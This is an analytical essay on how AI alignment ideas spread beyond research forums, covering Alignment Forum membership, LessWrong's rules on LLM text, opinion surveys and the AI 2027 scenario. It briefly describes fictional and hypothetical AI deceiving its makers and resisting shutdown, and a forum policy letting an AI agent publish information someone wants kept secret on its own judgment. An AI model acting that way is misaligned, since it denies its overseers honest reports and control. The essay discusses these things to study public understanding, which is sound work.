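The ban is hard to judge because only the newcomer's account is available. The moderator's refusal to read closely is defensible, since a plan for aligning AI might take hours to evaluate, and someone with a bad plan can often revise it faster than a moderator can read it. One moderator gave a similar reason for turning away fiction by new users, saying it is hard to judge from the first few paragraphs and takes too long to read in full. The staff do advise newcomers to start with something short, so that they hear about any serious problem before writing thousands of words. That advice would have saved this newcomer a good deal of effort if they had received it at the start.

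Nobody seems to have measured how often LessWrong refuses posts that its readers would have valued. But because moderators refuse some posts, the visible ones are a selected sample. If new users' posts on LessWrong look better argued on average than posts on r/singularity, part of the difference may come from this filtering.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

The plan would have almost no chance of appearing on the Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join its 50 to 100 members, "even if you are doing really great work". According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, administrators would probably offer membership only after several members were excited about a person's work.

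Nonmembers have two ways to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. They can publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it. If it is promoted, they can also join the forum's discussion of it. Or they can submit it to the forum directly. According to the FAQ, they will then get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post is refused. While they wait, the post appears on LessWrong, where members' comments can help the administrators decide. A new user's first post would presumably need to pass LessWrong's own review as well.

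The three-day promise followed a public complaint. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a PhD student describes trying to join while writing a review of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The student applied three times and never got a reply. Owen Shen, a co-author who was already a member, contacted a moderator on the student's behalf. Months after the first application, the student learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the staff promoted them. A moderator admitted that nobody was responsible for promotions at the time.

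Shen posted the review and handled the comments because the student couldn't reply on the forum. The student thought a forum closed to most of the field would miss good contributions and make AI safety look like a fringe interest. Having to enter through a site about rationality made this worse, since many academics wouldn't want their research to appear there.

An administrator apologized and explained that the "application" was really a way to submit information, which the staff consulted when they next invited people. Every member can promote other people's work as well as post, so the administrator compared members to curators and said that the staff invited only people they trusted to choose well.

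The administrator also defended keeping the forum closed. Researchers had told the staff almost unanimously that they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because discussion on most open forums was so poor. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough people, and sharing posts with LessWrong solved that problem because many researchers already read it. The administrator considered the arrangement more open than most academic discussion, since anyone could read the forum and comment on the LessWrong copies of its posts.

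The student replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and that it had been easier to get a safety paper accepted at one and discuss it there with other researchers than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. The student accepted that the forum could have a high bar but objected to "a waiting-and-hoping game" in which authors couldn't ask for their posts to be promoted or find out why they hadn't been.

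The administrator gave a good reason for restricting who could promote posts, but that reason doesn't explain why applicants received no answer. The administrator had also argued against a submission queue, because it would take a lot of work and leave authors without a response while they waited. According to the FAQ, the forum introduced a queue later that year anyway, and avoided the second problem by publishing posts on LessWrong in the meantime. The complaint may have prompted the change, though the FAQ doesn't mention it.

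The Alignment Forum's restrictions still frustrate people who know the subject well. One LessWrong user complained that they weren't allowed to post on the forum, wanted somewhere to share rougher alignment work, and listed several posts they thought deserved more attention. Another user had read one of the posts and called it bad, and didn't want to keep repeating a basic argument to people who hadn't read the standard material. The first user withdrew that example but kept defending another. A moderation queue wouldn't settle a disagreement like this, because the two users had read the same post and reached opposite conclusions.

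In 2023, during a discussion of stricter moderation on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka said that the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion. When the forum began, nearly everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's Sequences, but the field had since grown far beyond that group. Habryka rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum, which would leave LessWrong freer to shape its own culture. He expected changes within months and suggested renaming the forum, starting a broader one, or closing it and letting other people fill the gap.

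None of this seems to have happened. The forum was still running under its old name in August 2026, with its 2021 FAQ, and there is no sign that Habryka's team has started a broader forum.

### LessWrong's rules on text from language models

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which the staff adopted in March 2025, barred first-time writers from including any AI-generated text. Established users could include it if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The rough guideline was to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post.

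The staff later admitted that the ban on AI style had amounted to a ban on using LLMs to write at all. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In March 2026 they replaced it with a rule based on how the author produced the text, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The rule defines "LLM output" as follows.

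| Counts as LLM output | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised | A person's own wording of facts or arguments that an LLM helped to find |
| Text that an LLM wrote and a person revised | Code |

Authors must put LLM output in a labeled block that names the model, or in a collapsible section. Software scans the rest of the post and automatically rejects the post if that text scores too high for AI writing. The staff extended these automatic rejections to established users and lowered the score that triggers them. A newcomer can submit a post made up mostly of labeled blocks, but the staff warn that they probably won't approve it.

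An AI agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for its post. An unusual exception in the 2025 policy, still in force, lets an agent publish alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that releasing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. The exception applies even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret.

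The staff's main reason for the 2026 rule is that a post should be its author's testimony. They credit the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers care about the thoughts behind a person's words, and that an LLM's words have no such thoughts behind them. The staff say the rule doesn't depend on the second claim, because readers will form false beliefs about what the author thinks if somebody or something else produced the text. If readers ask why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't very confident.

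This argument is especially strong on LessWrong, where users pay close attention to how sure people are. An LLM that changes "I suspect" to "the evidence suggests" has altered the author's stated confidence, and the author may not notice. The argument is weaker for technical work that readers can check. Help with the wording doesn't make a proof less valid, although readers may still want to know whether the author understands it.

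One moderator partly disagreed with the announcement and wanted to go further. They worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about authors implying, by posting a text, that every sentence in it was worth reading. They would have made the labeled blocks look more like quotations, so that nobody skimming a post could mistake one for the author's own words.

### Objections to the LLM rule

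Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a full draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required labels on several of his popular posts, and he expected readers to take a label as a sign of "slop". He said that if the rule had been in force when he published them, he would have broken it or published elsewhere.

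Nanda suggested letting authors choose from a range of labels for how much an LLM had contributed. Habryka answered that labeling a post half AI-written wouldn't preserve testimony. LessWrong posts often contain phrases like "I was surprised by X", and readers need to know that someone really was surprised. Nanda then proposed that authors declare that they stood by a post as if they had written every word. Habryka said this was roughly his own standard, but he didn't trust people to apply it, because even many users with high karma had misjudged their own posts.

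The moderators settled Nanda's case in his favor. Habryka hadn't been thinking of dictation when he considered the policy, and he accepted light editing of a transcript. Another moderator reported that Nanda's posts had scored zero on the site's detector. The result was sensible, but Nanda had to talk to the staff to learn that the rule didn't mean what it seemed to, and a less well-known author might have given up instead.

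Another user argued more broadly against the rule in a LessWrong post, saying that the line between light and heavy editing was too vague, that honest authors would obey the rule while others ignored it, and that people writing in a second language would lose a useful tool. They proposed using votes to handle most bad posts and giving readers a filter for posts written without an LLM. They later accepted keeping the rule for users with little karma.

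A moderator called the argument confused because the new policy was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That is a fair reply about publishing, since authors can now include as much AI text as they like if they label it. But it doesn't address enforcement, which became stricter for established users.

A commenter gave a better defense of the rule. Readers can't evaluate every post in detail, so they use clear writing as a rough sign of clear thinking. If an LLM can make any post read well, that sign is no longer useful, and readers have to spend longer finding out which posts are good. The critic said this was the most persuasive argument they had heard, but still thought it would be better to measure effort directly, for example by tracking how long people spend on a draft.

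The critic also worried about false accusations, citing a study in which the detector GPTZero gave long essays written by humans an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. That figure is an average score, not the share of essays wrongly flagged as AI-written. LessWrong's moderators use a different detector, Pangram.

Even a good detector can wrongly flag many of the posts it catches when staff apply it to people who rarely break the rule. Suppose a detector flags 95% of AI-written posts and 1% of human-written ones. If half of newcomers' posts are AI-written, about 1% of the flagged posts will be human-written. If 2% of established users' posts are AI-written, about 34% of the flagged posts will be human-written. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why automatic rejection is riskier for established users' posts than for newcomers'. LessWrong can reduce the harm by letting authors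 appeal, though this only helps those who do.

### Labels and bans elsewhere

The EA Forum chose a milder policy than LessWrong's. At first it asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs. Some added disclosures they didn't need, while others put little effort into their posts and claimed to have edited the text substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels. It runs each post through Pangram, an AI detector, and adds "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written" if the score is high enough. Authors can check the label on a draft and dispute it with the moderators.

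The EA Forum's moderators designed their AI text policy so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. They described it as a "liberal" middle course between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. They reduce the visibility of low-quality posts but otherwise let readers decide what to read.

If ChatGPT had rewritten most of the newcomer's plan, LessWrong would probably refuse it, while the EA Forum would publish it with a label. A detector's mistake is also less serious on the EA Forum, where a human author would get an embarrassing label but people could still read the post. The label could put some readers off, though. One commenter there said they probably wouldn't read a post if an LLM had written half of it.

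Only some subreddits have an explicit rule about AI text. *r/under_the_algorithm* (2026), a data project on Reddit's AI rules, lets people look up any of 4,335 communities to see whether it has one and what position it takes. Moderators of subreddits without a rule can still remove AI-written posts as spam or low-quality content, but a newcomer would have more trouble predicting whether they will.

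Some recent subreddit rules are much stricter than LessWrong's. On October 24, 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about software whose code anyone can use and modify, announced a ban on AI content, including AI-translated posts. They also added requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI strongly opposes the rules and argues that these criteria have little to do with the software's quality. After a backlash, the moderators promised to revisit the rules, but by October 27 they hadn't reconciled the announcement with the exceptions they said they would make.

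People who write in a second language have the most to lose from a ban like this. On the EA Forum, they can use an LLM to correct their grammar or even redraft a whole post, though the moderators recommend adding a note to a redrafted post. LessWrong allows light corrections but requires a full redraft to go in a labeled block. Under the rules that r/opensource's moderators first announced, even an accurate LLM translation of a person's own words would break the rules.

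## Which alignment ideas reach lay readers, and by what routes

Alignment ideas reach people outside the forums where researchers publish them, but it is hard to say what lay readers gain from this exposure. A reader may have met the term "instrumental convergence", may be able to explain it, or may believe that advanced AI systems would seek power, and any one of these can be true without the others. Many people who have never heard the term expect a clever machine to resist being switched off. Thorstad can explain the idea in detail but doubts its catastrophic version.

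A LessWrong contributor got a glimpse of the difference by texting a few people to ask about an AI's utility function. All were comfortable with computers, and half had worked with them professionally. One guessed that the term meant "the purpose coded to the machine". Another answered that an AI does what it's programmed to do, and a third said they didn't really understand AI. The guesses were sensible, but nobody mentioned scoring or ranking outcomes, the part that makes the concept useful.

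### What people discuss on Reddit

In early 2026, an analyst searched Reddit with 40 phrases, including "AI safety", "AI alignment", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs". The search found 7,178 posts from January 29 to March 1, and the analyst kept 6,374 after removing off-topic communities. A program grouped the posts by meaning into 23 clusters, which the analyst then read through and interpreted. The largest cluster held only about 10% of the posts. The clusters covered subjects including jobs, regulation, AI-generated content, technical safety, business uses, and philosophical debates about personhood and alignment.

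The most negative clusters were about disruption that people were already experiencing or expected soon. They covered fear of losing work, AI-generated spam, broken trust in particular AI companies, cheating in schools and harm to creative careers, but not extinction. Posts about regulation and business adoption were close to neutral or slightly positive.

The size of each cluster is a poor guide to how common its subject is on Reddit. Because the sample came from searches for phrases such as "AI alignment" and "AI replace jobs", it probably contains far more posts about alignment and work than a random sample of AI posts would. The finding about tone also needs care, because a program that scores mood may rate a calm prediction of extinction as neutral and an irritated complaint about spam as very negative.

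*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examines what people post when a company releases a new model. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI companies and their products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to identify 236 recurring concepts in the posts that named a model, then compared posts from before and after each release.

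Much of the added discussion was about access, price, lost features and coding. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, largely because the company had demonstrated voice and video features that many users couldn't try yet. After GPT-5, people were angry that OpenAI had taken away the older model. Claude 4 was received much more warmly, mainly by people using it to write code. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 to 2,253 around the release of DeepSeek R1, and many of the new ones came from people who couldn't get the overloaded service to work.

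These findings don't show that alignment was missing from the subreddits. Rahimzadeh and colleagues told their software to look for how people "perceive and use" language models, and they excluded posts that didn't name one, so they may have missed general posts about whether AI would seek power. But the jump in posts around some releases suggests that an essay on alignment faces the most competition for attention when a subreddit is busiest.

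Some of the complaints are also about alignment work, though they don't call it that. Posts about limitations and censorship were part of the backlash to GPT-5, and they became less common after GPT-5.1. When a chatbot refuses a request, it is often because its developers trained it to refuse that kind of request. Many lay readers therefore first encounter alignment as an annoyance in a product, long before they learn the term.

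### What the public knows and believes

The pollster Eileen Yam told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that 95% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, which is a very low bar for exposure.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) reports a harder test. The group asked people, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who included AI or something similar, such as robots, rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026.

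With 300 participants, chance could move a result by about five points in either direction, so the rise since 2022 is too large to be a fluke. But the group calls its method rough and doesn't find the 34% very meaningful by itself. It also counts anyone who leaves AI off the list as unaware, even someone who knows the arguments about AI well but considers nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid likelier. The question therefore measures a mixture of knowing the idea and taking it seriously.

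The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closer to testing knowledge. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 US adults 16 questions about what AI can already do. Just under half of respondents recognized that AI can deceive people, and fewer recognized that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. High scorers were more worried, and 79% of them thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

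The quiz results may not show that people worry more as they learn more, because the quiz counted it as correct that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to choose those answers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers. In *Study Report*, Travis M. surveyed 403 people in the US in October 2025 and found practically no relationship between how much they thought they knew about AI and how concerned they were (a correlation of −0.06). Their greatest worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

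All of these surveys covered the general public. Nobody seems to have measured whether users of r/singularity, r/ChatGPT or any other subreddit understand alignment concepts. Counting how often they use a term wouldn't show whether they do, because people can repeat terms they couldn't define. It would be fairly easy to post the same short quiz on several subreddits and on LessWrong, although the people who chose to take it might not be typical of their communities.

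### What AI experts know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether experts know alignment concepts, but not whether lay readers do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academic researchers and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their own familiarity with several concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

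| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

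Field's detailed results show that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and that some of the others had heard of it or knew a little. The abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had even heard of the concept. The experts still knew it less well than Markov random fields, a specialized machine learning topic that 41% had never heard of or knew only by name.

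Before reading anything about AI safety in the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the concept that predicts such drives. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% believed roughly what the concept predicts without knowing the concept.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship program and had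 presumably joined it because they were already concerned.

Field also had each participant read one of four short texts. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one might have expected Russell's explanation to have a larger effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

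The survey doesn't compare experts with lay readers, and its 10% response rate could have biased the results substantially. It is still good evidence that technical skill doesn't guarantee knowledge of alignment. A researcher who posts on r/MachineLearning may know less about instrumental convergence than a hobbyist who has spent years on r/ControlProblem.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people's beliefs changed over about an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

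About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
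|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers moved most, and their confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The fall among experts is based on two people, so it could easily be chance.

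Before the talk, attendees' familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with their estimates. If hearing the arguments repeatedly made people steadily more worried, those who had heard a great deal should have given higher estimates than those who had heard a little. This is only weak evidence about the wider public, because everyone there had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and skeptics who knew the arguments may have stayed home.

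The results also call for caution because Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, without a comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when an hour of discussion might have changed what people meant by "a little". Most importantly, they didn't ask anyone to explain the argument, so an attendee could have left with a higher estimate and more confidence in it, but no better idea of how to defend it.

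### Links, reading lists and beginners' threads

A direct link gives readers the whole argument, if they open it. r/ControlProblem relied on this when it asked newcomers to read an introduction before posting. Reading the full version can affect people. In a 2022 LessWrong thread for basic questions, a machine-learning engineer described having "seen the light" after reading most of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A game developer with more than 30 years' experience had been optimistic about the singularity until reading *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Both wanted to know how they could help.

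These two are probably exceptional. Reddit users often vote on posts without opening them, so when someone links to a long alignment essay on a large subreddit, many readers will probably read only the title and perhaps the top comment.

Beginners' threads let readers ask about the step that confused them, which an essay can't do. The organizers of a monthly thread on the EA Forum told people that they needed no previous knowledge and didn't have to look for an answer first, and asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question. Volunteers working with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, collected questions and answers from the thread for a database that became AISafety.info, a site of short explanations for newcomers.

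In that thread, a participant asked why alignment researchers focus on human values and ignore those of animals. Several people, including Miles, replied that most of the difficulty lies in aligning an AI with anyone at all. The participant objected that many people would happily use an obedient AI to hurt others. Someone else conceded that researchers believe the standard answer partly because it is "an agreed assumption" in the field, and that it helps them avoid arguing over whose values should win. A newcomer who read only the standard answer would learn what many researchers think, but not how contested it is or why it is convenient.

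The threads are also only as reliable as the people who answer. On LessWrong, someone told a beginner that all machine-learning systems so far are utility maximizers, because training works by minimizing a numerical measure of error. This confuses the process that trains a system with the goals of the finished system, an important distinction in alignment research. AISafety.info's volunteers can revise an answer like that. People can also link to the site from anywhere, while the threads mostly help those who have already found a forum.

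### Videos, podcasts and news stories

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators, not forums. Respondents who scored well on the quiz relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while the rest relied mainly on social media and traditional news.

A video can take viewers through an argument step by step, with examples, and it reaches people who would never read a long essay. But it is harder to check than an essay because viewers can't easily search it or follow a link when they doubt a claim. Viewers can also understand a video without agreeing with it. The participant who asked about animals in the beginners' thread called Miles's videos "very informative and clear" but still disagreed with him.

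Podcasts leave more room for objections. At Harvard, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, a question that a short clip of Soares's talk would have left out. But podcast guests often skip the background, including definitions that casual listeners need.

News stories tend to shorten the argument further, keeping the event, the famous name and the striking number but dropping the premises, as the headline about Geoffrey Hinton's fears did.

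*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) offers a way to understand which alignment ideas reach lay readers. It draws on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals, to study "frames", the basic interpretations people use to make sense of AI. Two of the debates it identifies are whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up AI development or slow it down. A headline can easily convey that AI is a dangerous mind or that companies are moving too fast, but not why training might produce a system with the wrong goals.

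Researchers use these frames too. The experts in Field's study split along similar lines, with one group treating AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. News coverage may simplify a disagreement that already exists among researchers.

Existential Risk Observatory suspects that AI incidents and heavy media coverage in the summer of 2026 caused the recent rise in awareness. This is plausible, since news reaches far more people than any forum, but the group didn't test it. Awareness may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilization.

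### Screenshots and memes

A screenshot preserves the exact wording of a claim but loses most of its context, and a meme reduces the claim to a single image. The most famous image in alignment is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. People who remember it have learned that a harmless-sounding goal could be deadly, but not whether training would give a real system such a goal.

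Another popular drawing shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding a smiley-face mask. The mask represents the training that makes a chatbot friendly. The joke is based on a serious hypothesis, that the friendliness is a thin layer over something alien, but the drawing includes no evidence for or against it. LessWrong's staff used the monster in the title of their post about automated recommendations, so memes circulate among well-informed readers too.

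A cartoonish meme sometimes leads to a good question. In the LessWrong beginners' thread, someone asked how a paperclip maximizer only slightly smarter than a human could make sure that its improved successor would still care about paperclips. An AI that redesigns itself has an alignment problem of its own, and researchers have taken that problem seriously.

### The path of AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached lay readers by nearly all of these routes. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this fictional history of the near future on its own website in April 2025. Kokotajlo had posted an earlier forecast in a similar style, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on LessWrong in 2021. For *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging.

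In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. One of them, Agent-4, has goals that its makers didn't intend, and it deceives them. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can control. Readers who finish the story encounter deceptive AI, failed oversight and the pursuit of power as a means to other goals, without needing the technical terms. Five supplements explain the forecasts behind the plot, including one about what goals such an AI might develop.

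*AI 2027* appeared on LessWrong as well as on its own website. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and *The New York Times* covered it. In July 2025, the YouTube channel AI in Context released a dramatized summary that millions of people watched. Users of r/singularity and other subreddits also discussed the scenario, and a commenter there might have found it through the website, the podcast, the newspaper or another Reddit thread.

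Each version kept different parts of the scenario. The website had the supplements, the podcast gave the authors time to explain their reasoning, and the video kept the plot and the sense of alarm. A thread title might contain little more than the year 2027, although the authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. The newer versions also helped keep the scenario under discussion. A Reddit thread drops out of sight within days, but the video gave people a reason to start new ones three months later.

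Nobody seems to have collected these threads and checked how many commenters had read the scenario or could explain why Agent-4 turned against its makers. The closest evidence comes from Field, who gave some experts an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier, vivid account of the near future. The excerpt didn't change their opinions noticeably more than the other texts did. One respondent compared its projections to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and called them "bullshit thinking". A scenario can bring alignment ideas to a very large audience, but it ties them to a forecast. Readers who reject the forecast may also reject the ideas, even though the risk of an AI deceiving its makers doesn't depend on the forecast's dates.

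### How people find LessWrong

If lay readers followed these ideas back to LessWrong, some should appear in its community surveys, which ask how people found the site. The table shows the main answers from 2023 and 2024.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 16.3% | 17.3% |
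| A friend | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| A link on another blog | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The top answer is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long work of fan fiction in which Harry tries to understand magic by scientific reasoning. Yudkowsky finished it in 2015, and it was still bringing in readers a decade later. Slate Star Codex was Scott Alexander's previous blog. Most of these routes are fiction, essays or personal contacts, and many people who took them probably weren't looking for alignment research. In 2024, 23.8% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 28.8% answered "sorta".

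Neither survey lists Reddit or Discord as a major route. In 2024, people who had come from another blog or website could name it in a follow-up question. Of about 18 answers, only one was Reddit, while Hacker News and the blog Wait But Why got two each. News stories are even less effective at bringing people in than at spreading ideas accurately. Only five respondents in 2023, or 1%, said they had come through favorable coverage.

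The organizer of the 2024 survey also looked at people who had joined within the past year. Of 42 such respondents, nine had come from Alexander's blogs, eight from the Harry Potter story and seven from another blog. The count of 42 is a bit doubtful, because only 26 people said they had been in the community for a year or less when asked directly. Even so, the newest members seem to have arrived by much the same routes as the older ones.

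The surveys could still miss many people who came from Reddit. They record only one step of a route that may have had several, so someone who discovered the Harry Potter story on Reddit would probably credit the story. Another 16.5% of respondents in 2024 chose "Other". Some respondents also belong to both kinds of community. In 2024, 7.7% considered themselves members of r/rational, a subreddit about fiction with carefully reasoning characters, and 21.2% said "sorta". In 2023, about one in six respondents had found the survey itself through Discord.

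Only 279 people, all volunteers, answered the 2024 survey. It closed before *AI 2027* came out and before most of LessWrong's record traffic in 2025, so it can't show whether the scenario brought in a new kind of reader. A survey of members also can't count the people who followed a link from r/singularity to LessWrong, read part of a post and went back to Reddit.

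## How ideas change on the way

An idea nearly always changes when someone repeats it to a new audience, and most changes do no harm. A distortion is a change in an idea's content, scope or stated confidence that alters what the idea implies and that its author would reject. Authors sometimes reject a harmless rewording because they dislike the style, so their disapproval alone doesn't make a change a distortion.

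Suppose a researcher reports that an AI model has about an even chance of finishing a programming task that takes a skilled person five hours. "AI can do some half-day programming jobs, though it often fails" is a fair simplification, because it gives readers roughly the right expectations. "AI can work unsupervised for half a day" is a distortion. Someone who replies that the tasks are too artificial to matter is disagreeing honestly, because they are responding to an accurate version of the claim.

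People also reuse ideas on purpose. The paperclip maximizer has inspired a clicker game and a LessWrong account whose owner posted in character as a paperclip maximizer with limited abilities. Neither misleads anyone about the original argument.

One weakness of this definition is that authors may explain what they meant only years later, when they have a reputation to protect. It also doesn't test whether a claim is true, since a faithful retelling of a false claim isn't a distortion. Under this definition, four kinds of distortion are common in discussions of AI risk. People drop a condition from an argument, turn a thought experiment into a forecast, claim a measurement shows more than it measured, or retell a test scenario as a real event.

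### The paperclip maximizer

*Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Arun, clearly presents the usual version of the paperclip thought experiment. A capable AI whose only objective is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible might gather resources, resist being switched off, and eventually turn everything within reach into infrastructure for making paperclips. Arun says the thought experiment is about "poorly specified" AI. On this reading, the problem is that someone gave the machine a bad instruction.

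*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), the paper that made the paperclip example famous, uses it twice, and neither passage mentions a careless instruction. Bostrom first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a sole goal that was "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system and end up giving it this goal. He doesn't specify the mistake, which could be a careless instruction or one of many other errors.

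Yudkowsky's version is further from the popular one. According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he has said he meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment. In an outer alignment failure, developers give an AI the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they gave it, and that goal may look completely arbitrary to a human. The entry now describes tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The new name makes the popular reading much harder to sustain, because nobody would tell a machine to make molecular squiggles.

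A separate entry that Yudkowsky edited, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent entirely by its preferences. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts:

U = k × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

Here s₁ is the number of seconds the first paperclip exists, s₂ is the same for the second, and k is any positive constant. The agent takes whichever action it expects to produce the highest U. The definition contains no instruction, so the agent has nothing to misunderstand.

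The popular version of the paperclip argument leaves out the condition that making paperclips is the system's final goal, however it acquired that goal. The original argument applies to any powerful system with a strange final goal, and careful wording offers no protection. When the condition is left out, the obvious remedy is to phrase requests better or to build a machine clever enough to understand what people mean.

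Whether the popular version is a distortion depends on whose idea it is. It clearly departs from what Yudkowsky says he meant, but it is closer to a fair simplification of Bostrom's paper, in which the programmers really do blunder. Yudkowsky's explanation is retrospective, though, and the term "inner alignment" dates only from 2019. LessWrong's own entry as it stood in September 2020, preserved as GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, gave a different reason for choosing paperclips: the goal was very unlikely to be implemented and carried little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Editors later added the intended lesson and changed their account of the idea's origin from conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom to an earlier mailing list message by Yudkowsky.

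Retellings also tend to leave out how Bostrom's 2003 paper ends. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Citing the paper as a call to stop building AI therefore reverses its advice.

### Why a clever AI might still make paperclips

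The r/ControlProblem user who pointed out that Copilot understands "don't be an ass" also asked why an AGI that understands idioms wouldn't realize that nobody wants the whole universe turned into paperclips. To this user, an AGI that missed this would seem dumber than Copilot.

A superintelligence would realize what people meant, and Bostrom's thought experiment doesn't require a machine that takes requests literally. In 2003 he even suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their requests, which would reduce the danger from clumsy wording.

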